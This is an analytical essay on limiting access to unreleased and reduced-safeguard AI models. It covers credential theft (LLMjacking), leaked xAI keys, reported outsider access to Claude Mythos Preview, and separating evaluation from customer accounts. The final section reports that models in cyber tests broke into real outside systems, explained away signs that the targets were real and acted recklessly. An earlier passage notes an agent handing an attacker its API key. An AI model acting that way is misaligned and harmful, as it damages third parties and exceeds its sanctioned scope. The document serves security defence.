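So accounts need a limit on volume as well as time. A tester who checks answers by hand might send a few hundred questions a day, and a cap slightly above that would stop a thief from collecting half a million answers. Automated evaluations need much higher caps, and for some dangerous questions, one answer is enough to cause harm.

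Mandiant's 2026 cases came from financial services, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and that some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they cut off access.

Many of these thieves sell the access they steal. GTIG found some criminals breaking into companies and others running services that collect stolen access and resell it to subscribers. The thief who made the 500,000 calls was supplying Jet Night, a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. GTIG infers from the price that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled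 in 2026 and that criminals resell access at 40 to 60 percent below retail.

If access to a restricted model were resold, hundreds of strangers could use one compromised account. A thief with no use for Model 6 could still sell access to someone who wanted it. Google's reported cases involve models that anybody can buy, so the buyers were saving money. Buyers of access to a restricted model would be paying for something they couldn't get legally, and it's hard to say how large that market would be.

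Most often, the thieves got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, or a session token, which a computer holds to show that its user has already signed in. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, set up a fake sign-up page and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a live token. With that token, the attackers needed neither a password nor a phone code. Better sign-in authentication does little against this theft because the victim has already signed in, but narrow permissions still limit what a thief can reach with the token.

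### Reach that grows after the theft

An attacker who gets into an account may be able to increase *m*, the number of models the account can reach in the second formula. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. An intruder with a long-lived access key tried to use a cloud service's AI models, but the service blocked him. He then obtained temporary credentials, raised his permissions and completed the remaining access requirements through the administrators' website. In the first two minutes of heavy use, he sent nearly 200,000 requests.

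Counting only the models this account could query on the day of the theft would have given it a blast radius of zero. Similarly, in several of Google's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers used the stolen keys to switch them on. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that UNC6993 also tried to create more API keys. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to avoid usage limits. Revoking the original credential doesn't necessarily end attacks like these.

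The count of accounts that can reach a model should therefore include those that could give themselves access. Suppose the invented developer has ten administrators who aren't testers but can add anyone, including themselves, to the Model 6 list. The count then rises from 25 to 35, and the chance of a break-in from 11.8% to 16.1%. Requiring a second approver would bring that chance back down.

An account's reach can also grow without any attacker. For years, Google Cloud customers put certain API keys in their websites' public code, because the keys only identified a project for services such as maps. *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the security company Truffle Security's finding that these keys began to work for Google's Gemini models, without warning, as soon as someone enabled Gemini in the same project. Truffle found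 2,863 such keys live on the public internet. New keys also worked by default for every service enabled in the project.

The shared preview group has the same weakness, because existing members gain access to any model added to it. If the hypothetical developer added a seventh model, expected exposures would rise from 12 to 14 a year. The Gemini keys show how many credentials can gain unintended access this way, but not how many were misused. The Hacker News found no confirmed abuse, although one Reddit user blamed a stolen key for charges of $82,314 in two days. Google said it had begun to detect leaked keys and block them from Gemini.

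### Accounts that fall together

The first formula is correct only if each theft is independent of the others, which is doubtful for the 90 contractors. They may share their vendor's computers, sign-in system and help desk, so an attacker who takes over that environment could get all 90 accounts in an afternoon.

Suppose there is a separate 5% chance each year of such a breach. If at least one of Model 6's 25 testers is a contractor, the chance that an attacker gets into Model 6 rises from 11.8% to 16.2%. The extra risk goes away only if there are no contractors on the list. Reducing their number from ten to five doesn't lower it, because the attacker needs only one of them.

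Exposure counts don't measure how many different models the same breach reaches. The breach would produce 540 exposures under the shared group and, if contractors use 1.5 models each like everyone else, 135 under narrower grants. But if the contractors between them work on all six models, the attacker reaches all six under either arrangement. The developer has to consider which models a vendor's staff can open collectively, because limiting each contractor to one or two models may still leave the vendor with access to all six.

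The second formula is more reliable here because expected exposures are the same whether thefts happen separately or in clusters, provided each account's yearly risk stays the same. But an average of 12 exposures a year could come from a steady series of small incidents or from many quiet years followed by a very large one.

In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, criminals hid malware in software packages that programmers install, and the malware searched each machine for passwords and keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the data the malware collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. In a separate campaign, attackers used cooperating AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's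 *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

One breach can also compromise many accounts if a single service stores the keys to all of them. OpenCode, an AI agent for programmers, has a web service called Console that holds a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Team members send requests through Console without seeing the keys, so they can't copy or lose them. On the night of 16 October 2026, someone got into an old Console system that the company was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the company's statement that the attack affected 1.4% of Console users, and its email warning those users that the intruder might have obtained their stored keys.

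Users soon reported unauthorised charges, mostly of hundreds of dollars and in several cases of more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed the attackers had, and OpenAI returned used credits to its customers, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenCode called the incident a distillation attack, meaning the thieves wanted the models' answers to train a model of their own. Some experts TechCrunch consulted doubted this. As of 20 October, OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

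Fine-grained permissions carry a similar risk, because the service that makes every access decision is a single point of failure. An attacker who controls it can approve their own requests, however narrow the rules are. A shared group also needs a service to check its list, so this risk isn't a reason to prefer the group, but it means the 11.8% figure is too optimistic for any real system.

### Models that differ in danger

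The total of 12 exposures gives equal weight to a filtered model and Model 6. The developer can correct for this by counting each exposure of Model 6 as several exposures of a filtered model. The table also includes a compromise in which the developer keeps the shared group for the five filtered models and makes a separate list of 25 people for Model 6.

| One exposure of Model 6 counts as | Shared group | Shared group, separate list for Model 6 | Narrower grants for all models |
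|---|---|---|---|
| 1 filtered exposure | 12 | 10.1 | 3 |
| 10 filtered exposures | 30 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 filtered exposures | 210 | 22.5 | 15.4 |

If Model 6 is 100 times as dangerous as the others, the separate list alone achieves about 96% of the reduction from narrowing access to every model. It also takes much less work, since the developer maintains only one extra list of 25 names. If all six models are about equally dangerous, the separate list achieves little, and the developer must narrow access to all of them to get most of the benefit. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a developer that can't say which of its models are most dangerous will have trouble deciding where to focus its effort.

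### How long a thief goes unnoticed

METR reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was open to the internet behind a Google sign-in. A fault in the app, which the researcher had built with AI-generated code, silently turned the sign-in off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000 if the model's developer had not given METR the credits for free.

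METR's staff missed the theft partly because large evaluations had accustomed them to heavy use and odd errors. Their dashboard also didn't show all staff the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. Because METR wasn't paying, it received no bill and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Heavy use could also hide a theft during preview testing. If the invented developer's testers run thousands of automated questions a night against Model 6, a thief's questions may be hard to pick out.

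The key's limited scope contained the damage. METR keeps credentials for public models separate from those for restricted models, meaning non-public models and models without their normal safeguards, and this researcher had only the public kind. The thief had access for three weeks but, as far as METR and its outside security consultant could establish, never accessed a restricted model. This is a single case, but it's good evidence that narrow permissions can still limit damage when monitoring has failed.

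In May, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it included some outputs from sensitive ones. METR believes that nobody took them.

Faster detection can partly make up for broad access. If each compromised account stays open for 21 days, the shared group's 12 expected exposures add up to 252 days of exposure a year, compared with 63 under narrower grants. To get the shared group down to 63 days, the developer would have to find thieves in just over five days. But this comparison overstates the benefit of faster detection because it treats every day as equally harmful. The thieves in Google's cases did an enormous amount on the first day, and narrower grants limit the harm from the first request onward.

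Many organisations leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed were working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Automatic expiry would have disabled them even if nobody noticed the leak. It can also be hard to reconstruct what a thief did. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to find the starting point of a break-in that lasted 400 days.

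### Estimating the inputs

There is no public estimate of *p* for preview accounts. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, including 1,275,105 for AI services, 81% more than the year before. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the trend is plausible given how many more people are writing software with AI. Turning the count into a rate would require knowing how many AI keys exist, and the result would still be a rate of leaks, many of which never lead to abuse.

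Percentages can mislead in the same way. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* found that 83% of compromises involved stolen or abused identities, but this figure doesn't show how many identities are compromised. OpenCode's 1.4% is nearly three times the assumed yearly figure and looks closer to what the formula needs, but it comes from one incident at one company. That company drew attention because it had a breach, and the calculation leaves out the many services that had none that night.

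Nearly all the victims in these reports were customers of AI companies, not developers. Most were paying for released models on ordinary cloud accounts, and they measured their losses in dollars. A developer's preview accounts are far fewer and probably better guarded, but more attractive to a capable attacker, so their *p* could be higher or lower. The harm might also be serious even when the bill is small, since one useful answer from a reduced-safeguard model costs the developer only a few cents. The known cases in which outsiders reached unreleased models, such as those involving Claude Mythos Preview and keys from the AI company xAI, are too few to estimate a rate.

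The share of permissions that people don't use is easier to find out. In the invented example, members need 1.5 of six models on average, so three quarters of the shared group's access is unnecessary, which is the only reason expected exposures fall by three quarters. If members needed five of the six, exposures would fall only from 12 to 10, and narrower grants would hardly be worth the trouble outside Model 6. GitGuardian's figures are weak evidence that unneeded access is common, because they measure old credentials rather than unused permissions. Of the problems it flagged in its customers' machine credentials, 60.4% were secrets still in use long after their owners should have replaced them. A developer could measure the share of unused permissions from its own logs by comparing the models each member can use with those the member has used in the past three months.

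A developer can compare the two arrangements without knowing *p*, because the ratio of 12 to 3 is the same at any value. But it needs *p* to decide whether the reduction is worth the added delay and paperwork. At 0.5% a year, narrower grants prevent nine exposures annually, which would justify a good deal of both. At 0.01%, they prevent fewer than one every five years, and their value would depend almost entirely on how much harm a single exposure of a model like Model 6 could do.

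## Cases in which one credential opened unreleased models

The exposure counts for the invented developer assume that one account can open several unreleased models. Public reports describe three real credentials that apparently could. Two were keys to models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and their holders published them by mistake in 2025. The third belonged to a worker at a contractor for Anthropic, and a group of outsiders reportedly used it in April 2026 to reach Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a different kind of case, in which the models themselves got into other organisations' systems.

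### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a limited number of organisations would get access to Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg cited documents it had viewed and one unnamed person who feared reprisal. According to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), this person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

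Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* carries a longer extract from Bloomberg's story. The forum was a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly by running bots that search GitHub and similar sites for details developers have left unprotected. Bloomberg's wording suggests that its source was also the contractor worker whose access the group used. If so, the source had first-hand knowledge of what happened, but also a reason to make it sound harmless.

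According to the extract, the group got in like this:

1. The worker already had permission to use Anthropic's models and its evaluation software. The permission came from a company for which the worker had evaluated Anthropic's models under contract.
2. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed the format that Anthropic used for the locations of other models.
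3. The group used this format to make an educated guess at the location of Mythos Preview.
4. The guess was right, and the group could use the model.

The breach at Mercor was much larger than its part in this case suggests. In *Mythos*, a blog post that pieces together the public record, Kyars (2026) relays a report that Mercor was affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to language models. The attackers claimed to have taken terabytes of source code, databases and other data. In Bloomberg's account, the Discord group needed only a naming pattern from this data to work out where to look. Their permission to enter came from the worker's account.

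It isn't clear whether "location" here means a separate web address for each model or a name inside the request. Many providers run all their models behind one address and have users name the one they want. If a company's models were called `atlas-4` and `atlas-5`, someone with an account could try `atlas-6`. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who wrote that the outsiders got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry was repeating secondhand reports. Kyars looked for a credible source that gave the actual address or model name and found none.

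Under either reading, correctly guessing the address should have produced an error message. Kyars makes this point against the popular account that the group broke in by guessing.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. Its members gave Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity questions so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use a "slew" of other unreleased Anthropic models. The published extracts do not include the names or number of these models.

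### What Anthropic confirmed and what rests on one source

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" to Mythos Preview through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. This leaves open whether the report was true. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. That is reassuring about the model weights but less so about the model's use, because being able to query Mythos Preview from a vendor environment would be enough for everything Bloomberg described.

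| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic investigated a report of access through a vendor | Anthropic's statement |
| The access did not spread beyond the vendor | Anthropic found no sign that it did, and no independent check is public |
| The group used Mythos Preview from 7 April | Bloomberg's source, with documents, screenshots and a demonstration |
| The group combined a contractor worker's access with a guess | Bloomberg's source |
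| The group could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source |
| The worker's permissions were too broad | Inference from the source's account |

A live demonstration is good evidence that the source could use the model, but weaker evidence of how the group got in, and weaker still of what else they could reach. Nearly all of the dozens of articles that retell the story rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence.

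Later reports changed some details. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* dates the launch and the group's first access to 10 April instead of 7 April. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker opened the model to colleagues, while Bloomberg describes members of a Discord channel. It is also unclear whether the other members signed in as the worker, used a copied key or sent their questions through the worker's computer. These differences affect which controls would have helped.

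Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that the vendor's identity was unknown and the full scope of the access unclear. More than six months after Bloomberg's report, no outcome of the investigation seems to be public.

### What the vendor account's permissions may have been

Anthropic has not described how it had set up the worker's permissions. Kyars infers that authorization "appears to have been bound too loosely" to the vendor environment or the evaluation account, so that anyone who had the account and knew the model's location could use the model. This is the most likely explanation, but several different arrangements would produce the same result:

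- The worker belonged to a group or role that covered every preview model, including new ones.
- The vendor's environment had its own broad permission, and Anthropic's systems did not distinguish between the people working inside it.
- The endpoint checked only that the user had signed in, because of a fault or because nobody had yet written a rule for the new model.
- The worker had specific permission to test Mythos Preview and let the others share it.

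The last arrangement would mean that the permissions were correct and the worker abused them. The guess makes this less likely, because a developer would normally tell an evaluator where the model is, so the worker should not have needed stolen data from Mercor to find it.

The claim about other unreleased models also suggests broad permissions, but less clearly. A contractor with five separate grants for five real assignments could also be said to have access to a slew of unreleased models. Distinguishing broad permissions from separate grants would require knowing which models the worker was supposed to be testing.

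A reader commenting under the Slashdot extract guesses, without offering evidence, that Anthropic controlled access through "some kinda tech-preview group membership". A shared group would explain what happened, but so would the second and third arrangements in the list, and there is no good reason to attribute any one of them to Anthropic.

### Two leaked xAI keys

The first xAI case is better documented, because an outside company examined what the credential could do. On 1 May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a computer security news site, reported that a technical employee at xAI had exposed a private API key in a GitHub repository. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys publicised the leak on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, noticed his post.

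GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. They included an unreleased model called `grok-2.5V`, a development version called `research-grok-2p5v-1018`, and private models such as `tweet-rejector` and `grok-spacex-2024-11-04`. The key also opened public Grok models. GitGuardian told xAI that anyone with the key could use the company's interface under the employee's identity. So the key apparently gave all the access of a very broad account, regardless of what the employee had needed it for.

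GitGuardian had warned the employee about the exposed key on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. Removing the repository hid the key from new visitors, but anyone who had already copied it could use it until the key was cancelled. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when xAI cancelled it.

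Unlike Mythos Preview, these models, one of which was for rejecting tweets, raised concerns about leaked information rather than about helping someone attack infrastructure such as a power station. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought that xAI had fine-tuned some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, and Caturegli warned that such models might unintentionally reveal details of internal projects. A developer that ranks its models only by how much harm they could do in the wrong hands would overlook this risk, which may justify a short access list even for a small model that is otherwise harmless.

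KrebsOnSecurity reported no misuse of the key. Caturegli saw no indication that it gave access to federal government data or users' data, but he considered two months of public exposure a sign of weak key management and insufficient monitoring.

The second leak came ten weeks later. *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025), published on 14 July 2025, reported that Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had accidentally published a private xAI key the previous weekend. The key let anyone interact directly with more than four dozen of the company's models. The count doesn't show how many were unreleased, but few companies sell that many models to the public. It is also unclear why a government employee had a key to so many models.

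In the two leaks, two people with different employers held keys that each opened dozens of models, which suggests that the first leak wasn't just the result of one employee's unusual account. The access could have come from a shared group, a very broad role, or an interface that gave every internal key the same access. The public record doesn't show which.

### Which controls would have helped

The table compares the three cases and gives estimates of what four controls would have done in each. The estimates are inferences from the public accounts and are least certain for the second xAI key.

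| | Claude Mythos Preview | First xAI key | Second xAI key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose credential | A worker at a contractor for Anthropic | An xAI employee | A US government employee |
| What it opened | Mythos Preview and reportedly other unreleased models | At least 60 private or fine-tuned models | More than four dozen models |
| How long it worked | Reportedly at least two weeks | At least 59 days | Unclear |
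| How it came to light | A source spoke to Bloomberg | GitGuardian's scan and a LinkedIn post | KrebsOnSecurity reported it |
| Permission for each model | Probably stops it | Cuts 60 models to the few needed | Cuts the number of models |
| Expiry | Shortens it, perhaps | Shortens it | Depends on the key's age |
| Device binding | Stops outsiders' own computers | Stops it | Stops it |
| Anomaly detection | Might catch it | Would catch heavy use | Would catch heavy use |

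If the system had checked the worker's account against a list of people assigned to Mythos Preview, the correct guess would not have given the worker access unless they were on the list. Similar per-model permissions would not have prevented the leak of the xAI keys, but they would have reduced the damage. A key that a programmer uses to test one model needs to open only that model, even if the programmer is allowed to use 60.

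METR's stolen key had a narrow scope, so the thief could not use it to reach restricted models. The xAI employee's key, however, would have let anyone who found it use dozens of private models.

GitGuardian's first warning shows that the xAI key was public by 2 March. If xAI's keys had expired after 30 days, this one would have stopped working by 1 April, at least 29 days before GitGuardian found it still valid. With a seven-day limit, it would have stopped by 9 March. Programmers would have to replace expiring keys more often, and some will write scripts to renew them automatically. Expiry doesn't help if such a script stores its own long-lived credential in the same repository.

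In the Mythos Preview case, the group reportedly got in on the first day, so no realistic time limit would have kept them out if the worker still had work to do. The Next Web describes the worker as employed at the contractor at the time, and such a person could probably have renewed a weekly grant. Breached.company writes that the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which may mean the work had ended. If it had, a grant that expired at the end of the assignment would have kept the group out.

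**Device binding** ties a credential to a particular computer. The computer creates a secret number and stores it in a protected chip, and the server records a matching public number. With each request, the chip uses the secret number to produce a signature, which the server checks. Someone who finds the credential on GitHub can't produce the signature, so the server refuses the request.

This control would have made both xAI leaks harmless. It would also have blocked any member of the Discord group who signed in as the worker from another computer, but the worker could still have used the model personally or run a bot on an approved laptop to pass on other members' questions. The control is harder to use for programs that move between cloud servers, because each new server needs its own secret and someone has to decide which servers to trust.

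Anomaly detection software can look for unusual behaviour, such as a key that is suddenly used from a new country or to call 40 models in an hour. The Discord group asked for simple websites to avoid attention, so a filter that looks for dangerous questions would not have flagged its requests.

Use of Mythos Preview by someone not assigned to it would have been a better warning sign. But the software can detect this only if it has a record of assignments. A developer with that record could refuse the request instead of just flagging it.

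Anthropic's monitoring does seem able to catch some intruders quickly. In a separate incident in October 2026, outside researchers got into some of the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers, from a group called Cathedral, used an AI agent to find a way in, and that Anthropic said it had noticed part of the activity before they reported it. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) traces the weakness to another company's business software and reports that Anthropic closed the access the same day. The intruders didn't reach model weights, source code or users' messages to Claude. The comparison with April is imperfect, because the Discord group used an approved account for tasks that looked ordinary, which is much harder to spot than an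 agent searching for a way in.

A leak warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. GitGuardian detected the first xAI leak on or before 2 March, and the key worked for another 59 days. The warning had gone to the employee who leaked the key, who may not have read it or understood how serious the leak was. Sending such warnings to the security team, or automatically cancelling any key that appears in public code, would have ended the exposure on the first day. Automatic cancellation will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but a programmer whose key has become public needs a new one anyway.

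### Whether an insider defeats any permission scheme

Sceptics can reply that this argument does not address the Mythos Preview case, in which the contractor worker was an authorised insider with a valid account and real evaluation work. An insider can type in a friend's questions and send back the answers, or lend someone a laptop, and the system will register only approved work by an approved person. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio Technologies, was more broadly pessimistic, telling SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail.

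The sceptics are right that permissions can't stop an insider from sharing a model he needs for his job. If Luc, the invented developer's French-language reviewer, decides to share Model 2 with his friends, roles and attributes won't stop him, because he needs access to review it. The developer can only cap his requests, which limits how much he can share, and make it more likely that someone notices.

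An insider can't share a model that he can't use himself, so the harm he can do depends on how many models the developer has given him access to beyond the ones he works on.

Whether separate permissions for each model would have kept the group out of Mythos Preview depends on the worker's assignment. If the assignment included Mythos Preview, the group could still have reached it, but not any other unreleased model that the worker had no reason to use. If the assignment did not include it, the permissions would have blocked this route to Mythos Preview. The group had to guess the model's location, which makes the second possibility more likely.

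The contractor's company may also have been hired to test Mythos Preview while this particular worker was assigned to something else. In that case, a permission covering the whole company would have let the group in, while one limited to named evaluators would not have. Developers may prefer company-wide permissions because the outside firm knows better than they do who is working on what. To limit access to named evaluators, they would have to ask the firm for names and update the list whenever an evaluator joins or leaves.

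Narrower grants don't stop a dishonest insider from requesting more access. But the Discord group apparently needed only to try a location for the model and see whether it worked. With a separate grant for each model, the worker would have had to request Mythos Preview by name, state a purpose and get past an approver who might check that purpose against the contract. Some insiders would succeed, but the request would leave a record of their name and false reason, which would discourage people who, like this group, mainly want to play with new models.

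In accidents like the xAI leaks, the scope of each credential matters more than the trustworthiness of its holder. The insider argument has little bearing on these leaks, because neither person seems to have meant to share anything. The employee might have had good reasons to use all 60 models, but the key in the repository didn't have to open all of them, and its owner would have lost nothing if it had been limited.

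Access is harder to control when thousands of people legitimately need a model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but that thousands of people inside them probably had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it was bound to happen". The number is Lindner's estimate, and the group reportedly got in through an evaluation contractor, which may not have been one of those companies. But his reasoning is sound. At the 0.5% yearly theft rate assumed for the invented developer, an attacker would be almost certain to take over at least one of 2,000 accounts within a year. If all 2,000 people need the model, narrower permissions won't reduce the number of accounts, so the developer must either admit fewer people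 or protect each account better.

Lindner also believed that China must already have had access if a random Discord group did. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, asked why anyone should not assume the same of Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies. There is no public evidence that any of them used Mythos Preview. One of the hobbyists already had an account, which a foreign agency would have had to obtain. But agencies recruit insiders and steal credentials, and an account with broad permissions would be worth more to them than to people who build simple websites. Checking each user's permission for each model would make most contractors' accounts useless to a spy who wanted Mythos Preview. The spy would have to find someone who worked with it.

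## Keeping evaluation access apart from customer access

Most outsiders who work with a restricted model are either testing it for the developer or using it in their own business. Testing and ordinary use need different versions of the model and different limits. A developer that allows both on one account has to give that account the access needed for the more dangerous activity.

### What evaluators need that customers don't

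Evaluators often need a version of a model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) cautioned in August that tests of such versions don't show how its public models ordinarily behave. Evaluators also need models early, while the developer can still change them. For its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

A model that fails a task nine times may succeed on the tenth, so evaluators repeat each task and send many requests. Anthropic notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times.

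A preview customer wants a model that will behave the same way next week, because a change may break a product built on it. The customer normally wants the safeguards too, since they make the product harder to misuse.

| | Evaluation access | Customer access |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Often an early checkpoint or a reduced-safeguard version | A stable version with safeguards on |
| Requests | Large automated batches | Ordinary use |
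| Dangerous-looking questions | Expected | Rare, and worth a warning |
| Who sees the answers | A few testers | The customer's staff and perhaps the public |
| When access should end | When the evaluation ends | When the contract ends |

### One account for both jobs

Suppose the invented developer hires a security company to test Model 6, the version with reduced safeguards, and also lets the company build a product on Model 2, which has filters on. The company uses one account for both.

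Suppose an engineer copies a settings file from the test program to the product and accidentally leaves it set to use Model 6. The account has permission to use Model 6, so the endpoint accepts the requests, and the company's customers start getting unfiltered answers. If the test program is instead set to use a filtered model, it will record refusals, and the testers may conclude that the model can't do something it can.

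The account's request limit also has to be high enough for the tests. If the tests need 50,000 requests a day and the product needs 500, anyone who steals the product's key can send 100 times as many requests as the product needs.

The thief is also much harder to notice when the product and the evaluation share an account. Suppose a monitoring program marks two of the product's 500 daily requests as possible attempts to plan an attack, and 40,000 of the evaluation's 50,000, because the tests ask for attacks. If the thief sends 100 such requests through a separate product account, the daily count of marked requests rises from two to 102. On the combined account it rises from 40,002 to 40,102, which is too small a change to stand out.

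When the evaluation ends, the developer can't close the account without switching off the product. The developer could instead remove Model 6 from the account's permissions, but someone has to remember to, and the product will keep running either way.

A shared preview group has the same faults on a larger scale, because its membership list doesn't show which of the 400 members are supposed to be testing Model 6.

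### A separated design

The developer can avoid these problems by giving each job its own account and its own route to the model. For Mira, an engineer at the security company who works on both the tests and the product, the arrangement would work like this:

1. Mira gets one account for the evaluation and another for the product. The developer links both to a single record of who she is.
2. An approver opens evaluation E20, which names Mira's evaluation account, Model 6, the purpose of the tests and an end date of 28 April. The account has no permissions outside E20.
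3. The developer serves Model 6 from a separate endpoint. The customer endpoint has no connection to Model 6, so a request for it there fails, whoever sends it.
4. The developer issues a key for E20 that works only at the evaluation endpoint and expires on 28 April.
5. The company runs the tests on a network that can reach the evaluation endpoint and nothing else. The endpoint refuses requests from any other network.
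6. The evaluation endpoint keeps its own log and records the number E20 with every request. Few people can read the answers, because some of them may be dangerous.
7. The developer sets a quota from the test plan. If the plan has 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and about 50 requests per attempt, it needs 100,000 requests, and a total of 120,000 leaves some room for errors.
8. On 28 April, the evaluation account, its key and any unused quota lapse together. The product account keeps working.

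The separate endpoint does the most to prevent accidents, because a customer endpoint with no connection to Model 6 can't serve it even if the rule forbidding customer access contains a typing error. The single record for Mira keeps her from requesting access with one account and approving it with the other.

A quota for the whole evaluation also limits misuse of a stolen key better than a daily quota does. Someone who steals the key after the planned tests have finished can make only the 20,000 requests that remain. A daily limit of 50,000 would allow them that many requests every day.

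The key needs special care when the model under test is an agent. A control program sends the model a description of its situation, receives the model's next command and runs it in the test environment. If the control program keeps its key in the same environment, the model can find the key with an ordinary file search. The company can instead put a relay outside the test environment. The control program sends its requests to the relay without a key, and the relay adds the key and forwards them to the model's endpoint. A misbehaving model can still send requests through the relay, but it can't take the key elsewhere, and the company can switch the relay off. An attacker may target the relay instead, as one did with OpenCode's store of customer keys, so the relay should hold only the key for E20.

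If the security company later wants another preview model for its product, it has to apply like any other customer. If evaluators automatically became customers, the company would get permissions that nobody had considered for that use. It would also have a reason to please the developer, since a friendly report might lead to early access to the next model.

This arrangement requires a second login for Mira and a second endpoint for the developer. It would be excessive for a short test of a filtered model. Evaluators who want to know what the public gets should instead use an ordinary customer account, preferably one the developer can't recognise as theirs, because the developer could otherwise serve them a better-behaved version.

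### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

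The tests were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to find information hidden on a simulated target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment online. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that none of the instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise.

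The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before any of the others. Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

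The July disclosure covered six runs, four of which attacked the same target. Six in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, and if every run carried that risk independently, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35% chance of including at least one. The runs weren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a fault that almost never causes trouble in a single run still matters in an evaluation of thousands.

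Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away signs that the systems were real and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

Customer safeguards would probably have helped too. Anthropic tested the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, and found that they would have blocked the three incidents from July. Evaluators had good reason to work without those filters, but the test environment then had to provide that protection instead, and it failed to.

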